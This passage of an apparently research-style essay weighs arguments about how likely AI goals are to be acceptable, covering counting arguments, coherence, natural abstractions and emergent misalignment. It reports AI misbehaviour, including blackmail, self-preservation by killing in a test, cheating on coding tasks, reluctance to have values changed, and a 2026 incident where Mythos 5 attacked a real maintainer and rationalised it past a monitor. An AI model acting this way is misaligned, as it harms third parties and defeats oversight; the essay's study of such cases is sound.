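One answer is that this is another counting argument, since "nearly every weighting" also requires a way to count weightings. That is fair but does not seem decisive, because it is quite plausible that friendly goals are rare under any weighting that contains no information about people. The more serious problem is that developers don't use such a weighting. They train language models on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward behaviour that people want.

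Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the pessimistic argument to the creationist argument that a working protein is too improbable to have arisen by chance. The protein that lets us see green would be very hard to produce from scratch, but it is about 96% similar to the one for red, so it is fairly easy to produce by modifying that one. Developers likewise start from human data and earlier models. Gyges accepts the orthogonality thesis as a rough claim about what is possible, but not as grounds for thinking that disaster is nearly certain.

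A type of network can make up a tiny share of all possible networks and still be easy to get by training. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves like Pythia 31M, a small language model, is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. The chance of drawing any competent language model must be higher, since there are many of them, but nobody would try to get one this way, and training produces them routinely.

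In a 2026 online debate about counting arguments, one commenter started from very pessimistic odds and reached a moderate conclusion. The commenter put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at 1 in 10^9999. Building the system from a model pretrained on human text raised this to somewhere between 1 in 10^998 and odds of 10 to 1 in favour, or about 20% overall. Post-training, when developers later shape the model's behaviour, raised it to perhaps 50%. The commenter made these numbers up on the spot as an illustration, but they show where the disagreement lies. By the odds rule, the pretraining step requires a likelihood ratio of more than 10^9998, while the post-training step requires a ratio of 4.

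With such numbers, whether the starting odds were 1 in 10^9999 or 1 in 10^5000 hardly matters. The outcome depends almost entirely on what pretraining and post-training do. The commenter reached the same conclusion, and the critic accepted that counting provides some evidence, though less the further it gets from how developers train AI. Carlsmith makes a similar point with smaller numbers. If there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and one step of training can halve the set of candidates, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio. A large training run might have more than a million steps.

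This offers little reassurance. The steps only help if they remove schemers faster than they remove everything else, and it is not obvious why training would do that when a schemer scores just as well as an honest model. The critic in the 2026 debate used legs as an analogy. Perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet evolution produces legs without much difficulty. We know this from observing animals, but nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up a training process that produces "don't kill people" as reliably as evolution produces legs.

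Small details of training can decide which goal an agent learns. A commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Moving the coin around in only a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this. The researchers could not have worked out how many episodes to change by counting possible goals.

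### What "a small region" can mean

"A small region" has a fairly clear meaning once we specify a process for producing goals. If we fix the network's design, the training data, the rewards and the tests, and leave only the random choices open, the acceptable share is the proportion of training runs that would end in an acceptable goal. Like the probability of getting a long chord when a spinning pointer picks the chord, this proportion doesn't depend on how anyone describes the possibilities. Measuring it would require many runs and a reliable way to identify each system's goal, which is much harder than measuring a chord's length.

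We are also unsure which process developers will use and what it will do. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, for example, leaves open whether a system's final goals depend on the goals that pretraining made likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts instead from which motivations lead to behaviour rewarded by reinforcement learning. Several very different motivations do this, including wanting reward and having an almost arbitrary long-term goal. An estimate of the probability that an AI's goal will be acceptable therefore combines how often each possible process would succeed with how likely each process is.

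On this view, a tiny region of parameter space can contain most of the probability. If 90% of training runs ended in acceptable goals, the acceptable share would be 90%, however rare such goals were among random networks. Conversely, training might almost never produce some goals that look natural and common to us.

The choice of process also determines which constraints we can still apply. Suppose we give models pretrained on human text a 20% chance of having acceptable goals. That estimate already takes into account that such models learn human concepts, so treating those concepts as a further constraint would count the same evidence twice. If we start from random networks instead, we can still apply the constraint, but we have to estimate a likelihood ratio that may be thousands of digits long, which we can only do by studying what training does.

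## Does the risk fall if capable agents must have coherent goals?

Most limits on an AI's goals depend on how developers train it. Coherence looks like an exception, because the usual argument for it applies to any capable agent, however it was made. According to this argument, an agent with inconsistent preferences will needlessly give up things it values, and a capable agent would notice this and stop.

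### The money pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses the example of an academic who gets a job offer in 1955 to illustrate the problem. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because the extra prestige is worth a small loss of salary, but prefers C to A because the pay gap is so large. These preferences form a cycle. Starting with A, the academic pays the dean $20 each time to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

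An academic who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid this by stopping at C, because they know that after accepting B they would pay to go back to A. Gustafsson responds by putting the payment first. Suppose the dean first offers to let the academic pay $20 to keep A and end the discussion. If they refuse, he offers B for free, and if they refuse that, he offers C for free. Someone who refuses all three offers keeps A and pays nothing. But the academic knows that they would take C at the last step, since they prefer it to A. The second step is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first step a choice between B and paying for A, so they pay, as long as they still prefer A to B after losing $20. Foresight doesn't prevent this loss, because the preferences themselves are at fault.

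### What coherence leaves open

Even if every capable AI must have coherent goals, coherence hardly limits which utility function each one has. A paperclip maximiser always prefers the outcome with more paperclips, so its preferences can't form a cycle that someone could exploit to take its money. An AI that maximises human welfare passes the same test, and so do many AIs with objectionable preferences. *Utility Engineering*, a study of language models' utilities, found that GPT-4o's choices implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

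Suppose an agent has a preference between each pair of three outcomes: people flourish, paperclips fill the universe, or staples fill the universe. There are eight possible patterns of preference. Two are cycles, which coherence rules out, and the other six are rankings. Each outcome comes top in two of the six. With ten outcomes, there are about 35 trillion patterns, of which only about 3.6 million are rankings. Coherence then rules out all but about one pattern in ten million, but it leaves exactly as many rankings with people flourishing at the top as with paperclips at the top.

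The likelihood ratio of coherence therefore depends on how we classify the incoherent agents it rules out. Purely for illustration, we can give the eight patterns equal weight and call a ranking acceptable if people flourishing comes top. If the two cyclic patterns count as bad, requiring coherence lowers the chance of a bad goal from 75% to 67%, a ratio of 1.5. If they count as acceptable, because an agent with cyclic preferences is not much of a threat, requiring coherence raises the chance from 50% to 67%, a ratio of 0.5.

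The second classification may be closer to the truth for takeover, which probably takes long, consistent effort. Suppose that 70% of systems have bad goals, whether or not they are coherent. If an incoherent system with a bad goal has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a coherent one has a 50% chance, making every system coherent raises the risk from bad goals from 7% to 35%. These figures are invented, but coherence could plausibly raise the risk in this way. The acceptable region shrinks because some goals that were harmless in an incoherent agent are dangerous in a coherent one.

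Coherence has advantages too. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that an autonomous agent probably has to be coherent to be trusted in situations it wasn't trained on, since nobody can predict an agent whose choices in one case have no bearing on its choices in another. An incoherent system with good goals could also cause a disaster by accident. But coherence makes an agent's goal matter more, so it helps only if the goal is good. Developers can train for coherence by rewarding a model for behaving the same way when an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes, but *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) notes that such training can reinforce harmful traits as well as beneficial ones.

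### Goals that change as intelligence grows

Money pumps concern only the structure of an agent's preferences. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in 2024 that intelligence also affects their content. Taylor's obliqueness thesis rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and "diagonality", the view that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases.

Taylor first argues that, because computing power is limited, the form of an agent's preferences is correlated with its intelligence. Exact expected-utility maximisation in a complex world takes far too much computation for an agent of modest intelligence. A very intelligent agent can get closer to it, and has a reason to, because incoherent preferences expose it to money pumps. This is a reasonable objection to the strong form, but for estimating risk it is the same as the coherence constraint and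 has the same weak effect on which goals remain.

Another argument concerns an agent's ontology, its picture of what exists. Goals refer to things in that picture, and learning can change it so much that an old goal has no clear counterpart. Taylor suggests that paperclips seem most natural as a category at around human intelligence and less so above it, which would make paperclip maximisers rarer among superintelligences. But "person" and "suffering" are also everyday categories that physics doesn't use. Human welfare is probably harder to define in terms of physics than paperclips are, so the likelihood ratio could well be below 1.

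Taylor also observes that people who think hard about ethics tend to notice symmetries and adjust their values to fit. They are more likely, for example, to accept that one person's torture is better than dust specks in the eyes of a vast number of people, or that a perfect computer copy of a mind would be conscious. A superintelligence might take this much further. That seems unlikely to steer it away from paperclips, since valuing every paperclip equally is already very symmetrical. Ordinary human values would be more likely to change, because they include special concern for family, friends and people who are already alive.

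Beliefs and values are also hard to tell apart. An agent that thinks rain is twice as likely as we do, but cares half as much about everything that happens in the rain, will make the same choices as us. Taylor concludes that we can't assume an agent's values stay fixed as its beliefs change. If so, an AI that behaves acceptably now might develop a bad goal just by learning more.

Taylor's rough guess is that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off", or almost diagonal instead of at right angles, though Taylor says it is unclear what question this answers. Even a precise angle would measure only how strongly goals depend on intelligence. If every superintelligence ended up equally indifferent to people, the angle would be zero and all of them would have bad goals.

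In a reply to Taylor, the computer engineer Wei Dai wrote that alignment "seems as important as ever" as long as mature superintelligences can end up with different values and only some of those values match ours, or what ours should be. That seems right about whether the problem still exists. But it doesn't settle how likely failure is, because both conditions hold whether acceptable values make up 1% or 99% of the possible endpoints. Obliqueness could reduce the risk a great deal if most endpoints were good, but Taylor's arguments give no reason to expect that.

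### Would competition favour better goals?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay, treats devotion to paperclips as a handicap among competing AI systems. It goes further than Taylor by predicting which goals will last. The author argues that intelligence, unlike claws, is useful in almost every niche, and so expects agents that value intelligence for its own sake to outlast the rest. As weak evidence, the author notes that humans' primitive urge to explore the next valley has grown into a wish to map the cosmos.

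The main objection is that a system with a stupid goal only has to win once, because after it had defeated every rival, no competition would remain to change its goal. The author calls this the real crux and replies that holding on to power forever would take great intelligence. That could be correct about what the universe eventually contains, but it doesn't help people who have already lost control. A commenter on the essay also doubts that competition favours intelligence so consistently. Ants are very successful, and huge numbers of simple AI agents that replicate quickly and copy each other's methods might beat a few very clever ones.

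The effect on risk depends on how long competition has run. Early on, it has eliminated few goals, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. If it goes on long enough to matter, the surviving agents will want capability and options, which generally means resources that people also need, so the ratio is probably below 1. The essay's author thinks it far from obvious that a future without humans at the centre would be worthless, since other kinds of mind might also produce understanding and beauty. Someone who agreed would count a larger region of goals as acceptable, and selection for intelligence might then favour that region. But they would have to stop counting the loss of human control as a catastrophe in itself.

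### Does a capable agent have to be coherent?

Writers on AI risk often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent will pursue strategies that are bad by its own standards unless it maximises expected utility. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the cited theorems and found that none proves this. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximisation if and only if they satisfy four axioms. It doesn't show that an agent that violates the axioms can be exploited. Showing that requires money-pump arguments, which rest on further assumptions.

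Thornley focuses on the completeness axiom, which requires that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, they would choose the egg once a dollar was added to it, so if the dollar makes no difference, they have a gap in their preferences. A trader could exploit this gap if the person agreed to swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. But nothing forces them to accept both trades, and they can avoid the loss by never choosing something worse than an option they have already turned down. Thornley shows that an agent can follow this policy without acting against any of its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Gustafsson's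 arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps either.

Carlsmith doubts the argument for different reasons. An agent that refuses to lie now, even when this will lead it to tell five lies later, isn't minimising lies, but its preferences at any one moment can be perfectly consistent. The theorems don't cover changes over time. He also points out that it matters how much an agent loses by being incoherent. Charisma and energy seem to contribute much more to success than immunity to clever sequences of bets, so the pressure on an agent to become fully coherent could be weak.

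If Thornley and Carlsmith are right, coherence constrains an agent's goals less than it first appears to. This reduces safety very little, because coherence ruled out few bad goals anyway. It may even be good news, since people who expect capable agents to maximise expected utility also tend to expect them to resist shutdown. But an agent can have gaps in many of its preferences and still firmly prefer a world that it controls.

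### How coherent are current models?

*Utility Engineering* asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. If a model picked at random, a quarter of all triples of outcomes would form cycles, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles. Fewer than 1% of triples formed cycles in the largest models. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

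The same study illustrates how little we can tell from coherence about whether goals are good, since neither of the trends it found follows from coherence. As models grew larger and more coherent, they were more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, which is reassuring, but also less willing to have their values changed in future.

One weakness of the study is that its models only stated their preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and again found fewer preference cycles in more capable models. The models avoided tedious work and strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear.

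Another test gives no sign that a larger model in the same family is more coherent. Ajayi and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, running from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed on 41.3% of these seven-version sequences with reasoning switched off and 58.6% with it on. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%. Reasoning helped at every model size. The test is harsh, because a single dip anywhere in a sequence counts as a failure.

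Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether random noise around a single ranking could explain the remaining cycles. If it could, a model that picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time should pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. All seven open-weight models broke this rule more than noise allows. In many cases a mixture of several consistent rankings predicted the choices better, as if a different member of a committee answered each time. This matters for risk because a model could look acceptable on average even if one of its rankings was unacceptable, and a system that runs millions of times would often draw on that ranking.

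A model can also give consistent answers by following a crude rule. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the largest commercial models were 95–100% coherent in tests of time preference over horizons of one to five years, while most small open models scored below 50%. But Claude models got their perfect score by choosing the short-term option for any horizon under ten years, and two of them became inconsistent at longer horizons.

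These preferences may not motivate models to do anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes for each of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund an outcome if its essay, translation or other writing won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, a rate indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so they had room to improve. A promise in a prompt may be a poor incentive, and writing competitions are very different from a bid for power. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a coherent ranking as a goal that the model is pursuing.

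### Failing at random

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to the picture of a coherent AI with a bad goal. They ran models many times on the same questions and split the error using the formula error = bias² + variance. Bias is the part that stays the same across attempts, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

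The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share from variance stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

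In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM objects that the share of a system's error that is random is a poor guide to its danger. A superhuman system that made very few mistakes, but made them at random, would count as highly incoherent and could still be very good at achieving its goals. A reply from the paper's side accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence, and that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency across repeated attempts. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the questions might explain the link between long reasoning and incoherence. If a long argument can make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one can, longer attempts will disagree with each other more, whichever model produces them.

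Random failure would offer some protection against some disasters. An agent that has a 5% chance of ruining its plan at each step, and can't recover, would complete a 100-step plan about 0.6% of the time. But Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and they expect other kinds of error correction to help too. A commenter on RobertM's post also points out that AI companies are working hard to keep models on course for longer. Any safety from incoherence is therefore likely to shrink as models improve.

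The study's tasks also had clear correct answers, so the models' training had mostly rewarded the right thing. Hägele and colleagues worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, more capable models will no longer act randomly or fail to meet the training objective. Their remaining errors would come from the difference between that objective and what the developers wanted, so the models would consistently pursue the wrong thing.

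## Does the risk fall if AI goals are built from humanlike concepts?

Limiting an AI's goals to humanlike concepts restricts what those goals can be about, unlike requiring the goals to be coherent. If AI systems divide the world into much the same categories as people do, such as trees, promises, pain and money, they should rarely have goals about categories that no human could grasp.

For this to make a system safe, three things have to go right:

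- The system represents the concept. It has some usable internal notion of, say, human welfare.
- Its motives use concepts of that kind. What it wants is something a person could also name.
- It has the right motive. Of all the things a person could name, it wants one that doesn't lead to catastrophe.

An AI could understand human concepts without sharing human goals, just as a biologist who studies ticks understands what a tick wants without wanting it. An AI with humanlike goals could also do serious harm, as a con artist does when he wants money, understands trust, and ruins people.

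### Natural abstractions

The best-known reason to expect AIs to share our concepts is the natural abstraction hypothesis, from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He defines an abstraction as a summary that keeps only the information about a thing that is relevant far away. For someone across a field from a large oak, the tree's presence makes a difference, but the position of each of its molecules makes no predictable difference, because the random motion of the air molecules in between swamps any effect. A concept is natural if the summary stays much the same whatever we count as far away.

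*Alignment By Default*, which Wentworth posted in August 2020, applies this to AI. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain the trees, but nothing in it would single them out. Real neural networks can't track every molecule, so they need summaries. Researchers have found networks in which one neuron, or one direction in the activity of a few neurons, responds to trees. Wentworth thinks that "human" is a natural abstraction in the same way, and that people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. He argues that this could be true even if human values are a jumble of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, because trees are an evolutionary jumble too.

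He gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values. If they do, he gave only a 10–20% chance that ordinary training then produces an aligned AI. His overall estimate for getting an aligned AI this way was about 10% in the short term, and perhaps half that in the long term, when AI systems would be designing their successors.

Most of the pessimism comes from how developers teach a system what to do. If people rate an AI's answers, a system that already has a model of what people want can score well by using it. But raters make mistakes, so the system can score slightly better by using a model of what raters will approve, and a system that learns to do this ends up with the wrong goal. Wentworth's hopeful case needs ratings that are accurate enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to learn how the raters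 work. He wasn't sure that any ratings meet both conditions.

In a later comment, he explained that the 70% was his probability that the hypothesis is true and covers the things humans care about, and he raised it to at least 85%. He was now more uncertain whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth writes that a 99% probability of doom is entirely reasonable if natural abstraction basically fails. Comparing this with the 2020 figures gives a rough idea of how much he thinks shared concepts help. On these figures, the chance of a good outcome rises from 1% without them to 10–20% with them, so the odds improve from 1:99 to between 1:9 and 1:4, a factor of 11 to 25. The comparison is loose because he made the two estimates separately and alignment by default is only one way to avoid doom. Still, Wentworth thought in 2020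 that even with the right concept in place, ordinary training would fail at least 80% of the time.

### Do models converge on one picture of the world?

Researchers have done much more testing of a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whatever their data or design. Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten others that the image model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with the language model, then counted how many items appeared on both lists. Better language models had more overlap with the image models.

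Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with much larger collections. An image model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 items, but only 0.8% in one of 15 million. In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car, so both models find it. In a large one, the image model picks a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. The overlap held steady when the researchers lengthened the list of neighbours in proportion to the collection. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

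Some of the original evidence may also be an artifact of network size. Wide networks tend to look alike by chance, and deep ones offer more pairs of layers to search for the best match. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffled the pairing of images and captions to measure how much similarity arises by chance, and corrected for it. The trend towards a similar overall layout largely disappeared, but the same items still tended to be close together in different models.

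Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this correction may have gone too far, because the way it handles the search for the best pair of layers can make the overall trend vanish. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction, so they regard convergence on an overall layout as an open question. They also point out that ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer comparison than ten out of 1,024, which accounts for at least part of the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found.

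*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but adds that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, bears more directly on goals. It found that the models were similar mostly in how they process inputs, and not in the computation that turns those inputs into action. By one measure, untrained networks were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), so some of the similarity comes from their shared design.

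Models could also resemble each other and still differ from us. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a more direct test. If models and brains are coming to represent reality in the same way, whatever makes models more alike, such as scale, should also make their internal activity more like that of human brains.

This debate matters less for estimating risk than it might seem, because even the strongest version of the hypothesis is about how models represent the world, and an accurate representation of the world includes greed and cruelty.

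### From humanlike concepts to humanlike motives

A simpler reason to expect language models to share our concepts is that they learn from our writing. Carlsmith points out that pretraining on human text gives a model concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early in its development. He accepts that a system can know what a concept means without caring about it, but he thinks that having these concepts so early makes them more likely to structure the model's motives. When developers start to reward honest answers, the model already has a concept of honesty that training can build on.

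Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet people use contraception and eat ice cream. Pessimists see this as a warning that a training process can fail to instil the goal it selects for. Carlsmith replies that evolution is a different case, because humans had no concept of genetic fitness until quite recently, so natural selection could not have made them care about it.

This seems right, and it suggests why timing would matter. Biologists now understand genetic fitness very well, but hardly any of them try to have as many children as possible. Learning a concept after one's motives have formed may do little to change them. By contrast, our ancestors could recognise their own children long before anyone had heard of genes, and evolution led most parents to care about theirs.

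Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect current methods to produce a complicated mix of strange drives that happen to earn rewards in training, and call the resulting preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". An online appendix lists behaviour that they think fits this theory. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in an invented scenario, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. Grok called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update, and chatbots drove some users into delusion.

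Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that these behaviours are all distinctly human. They point out that Hitler was a real person. The three are not neutral, since they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them their work will destroy the world. But they are right about these behaviours, because blackmail, cheating and flattery are old human vices.

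They also have their own objection to the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can only act on the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. They think this makes it more like human learning, which often has predictable results. For example, a child who grows up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

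Barnett and colleagues' argument from everyday good behaviour is weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that we could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, since a plot to poison the office would also explain the cookies. But we dismiss that theory because we know a lot about coworkers, including that they have the same kind of mind as us and would go to prison for poisoning people. The two sides disagree about whether AI systems resemble coworkers in the ways that matter.

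The theory that AI has human drives is also rather hard to refute, because people have written about almost every kind of behavior, and so nearly anything a language model does will have a human precedent.

Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment often count strange failures as evidence, but not the many cases in which good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar inputs. He also observes that models that have deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests have mostly done so for reasons a person can follow, such as completing a task, being helpful or surviving. He has not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue for a truly alien goal. Even so, he finds some models' written reasoning fairly creepy, and he thinks it quite plausible that current systems' motives would prove very strange if we really understood them.

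A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay calls the question of alien preferences a distraction. The commenter says the risk of disaster would also be high if one human became superintelligent, because that person would want things the rest of us don't.

### Villains are humanlike too

Research on emergent misalignment suggests that a model's humanlike concepts include bad characters. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including the opinion that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

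In one control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, while the code itself stayed the same. Training on these examples did not make the model broadly misaligned. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant who wrote it, since someone who secretly sabotages a user's software is probably malicious in other ways too.

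In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI looked inside the models for the cause. They found a pattern of internal activity they called a "toxic persona". In ordinary text, this pattern is strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better.

If this explanation is right, the model didn't need to learn new concepts to become malicious. A villain and a helpful assistant both need to understand trust, harm and obedience, and a model trained on a lot of fiction can portray either. There may also be many different villains it could portray, since Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehave in different ways.

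The OpenAI researchers also found that retraining a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour. If bad traits come as part of a familiar character, good traits may too, in which case developers would not have to instil each one separately. But if so little training can restore a good character, a similar amount may be enough to remove it.

### Knowing that an attack is harmful

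A model can also apply a moral concept correctly without acting on it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

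During the exercise, the model had described the people it was attacking as "personas", so it may have sincerely believed they were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it directly about the maintainer.

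With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also included a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 had the concept of harming a real person, because it used the concept correctly when asked. But this knowledge made no visible difference to how often it attacked while working on the task. The explicit prohibition cut the attack rate from 100% to 12%. This suggests that the model's behaviour depended on human concepts, but that the task and its instructions influenced it much more than harm to a stranger did.

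Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably engaging in a kind of motivated reasoning. When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments, and every argument they classed as clearly invalid pointed towards the maintainer being simulated. The most common bad argument, which appeared in about 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files. They suspect that the underlying motive is to complete assigned tasks, but say that this is difficult to analyse. Such a motive would be familiar from people, who also find reasons why the rules don't apply when they badly want to finish a job.

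Other models had similar problems, though usually milder ones. In replays of the incident, six of seven models frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

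Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and each of the others in 8% or fewer. When Mythos 5 didn't attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Claude Opus 5 and several other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, as we would expect if those concepts had become part of their motives.

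The newer Claude models that behaved better were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it may not have believed that it was attacking anyone.

### Which bad goals would remain?

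Limiting an AI to goals built from humanlike concepts rules out few or many goals, depending on what "humanlike" means. If it means only that a person could state the goal, the limit rules out very little, and an AI could still aim to maximise paperclips. If it means that people commonly have the goal, the limit rules out far more, including nearly all goals of maximising something arbitrary, but it still allows an AI to seek survival, power or approval, or to finish a task at any cost. The evidence from current models fits the second meaning fairly well so far, since most of their known misbehaviour has a recognisable human motive.

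Ruling out alien goals can't lower the risk below the probability that a humanlike goal is bad. Suppose that alien goals, all of them bad, have a 90% probability, bad humanlike goals 9%, and acceptable humanlike goals 1%. Ruling out every alien goal leaves bad goals nine times as likely as acceptable ones, so the chance of a bad goal falls only from 99% to 90%. If the probabilities are instead 50%, 10% and 40%, it falls from 60% to 20%. These figures are invented, but they show why refuting the theory of alien drives wouldn't settle how dangerous AI is, since the risk would still depend on how likely humanlike goals are to be bad.

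Building an AI's goals from humanlike concepts lowers the risk less if some alien goals are harmless. Carlsmith thinks an AI could reliably refuse to seize power even if its reasons for refusing were quite unlike a person's.

An AI's concepts might also match ours only roughly. It might agree with us about broad categories but arrange the details differently, as the models that Koepke and colleagues compared did. Its concept of harm could then fit ours in everyday cases but diverge in unusual ones. For example, it might not count deleting a computer copy of a person as harm. A goal built on that concept would be bad even though it was worded exactly like a good one, and asking the AI about ordinary situations would not reveal the problem.

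Humanlike motives could also lower the risk by making bad behaviour easier to foresee. Carlsmith notes that the stranger an AI's motives are, the harder it is to predict how they will apply in a new situation. Developers who know that a model may cut corners to finish a task can at least look for that. But humanlike reasoning can mislead the people and systems that monitor the AI. Järviniemi and colleagues describe an incident involving Mythos 5 that Anthropic investigated. They report that the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's actions, because its reasoning made them look justified.

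## If training rules out badly behaved goals, are the remaining ones safe?

Developers can limit an AI's goals directly by rewarding good behaviour during training and penalising bad behaviour, such as blackmail. If this works well, it eliminates every goal that leads to visible misbehaviour in training. But different goals can lead to the same good behaviour in training, and they may lead to very different behaviour in situations that training never covered.

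### Goals that fit the training

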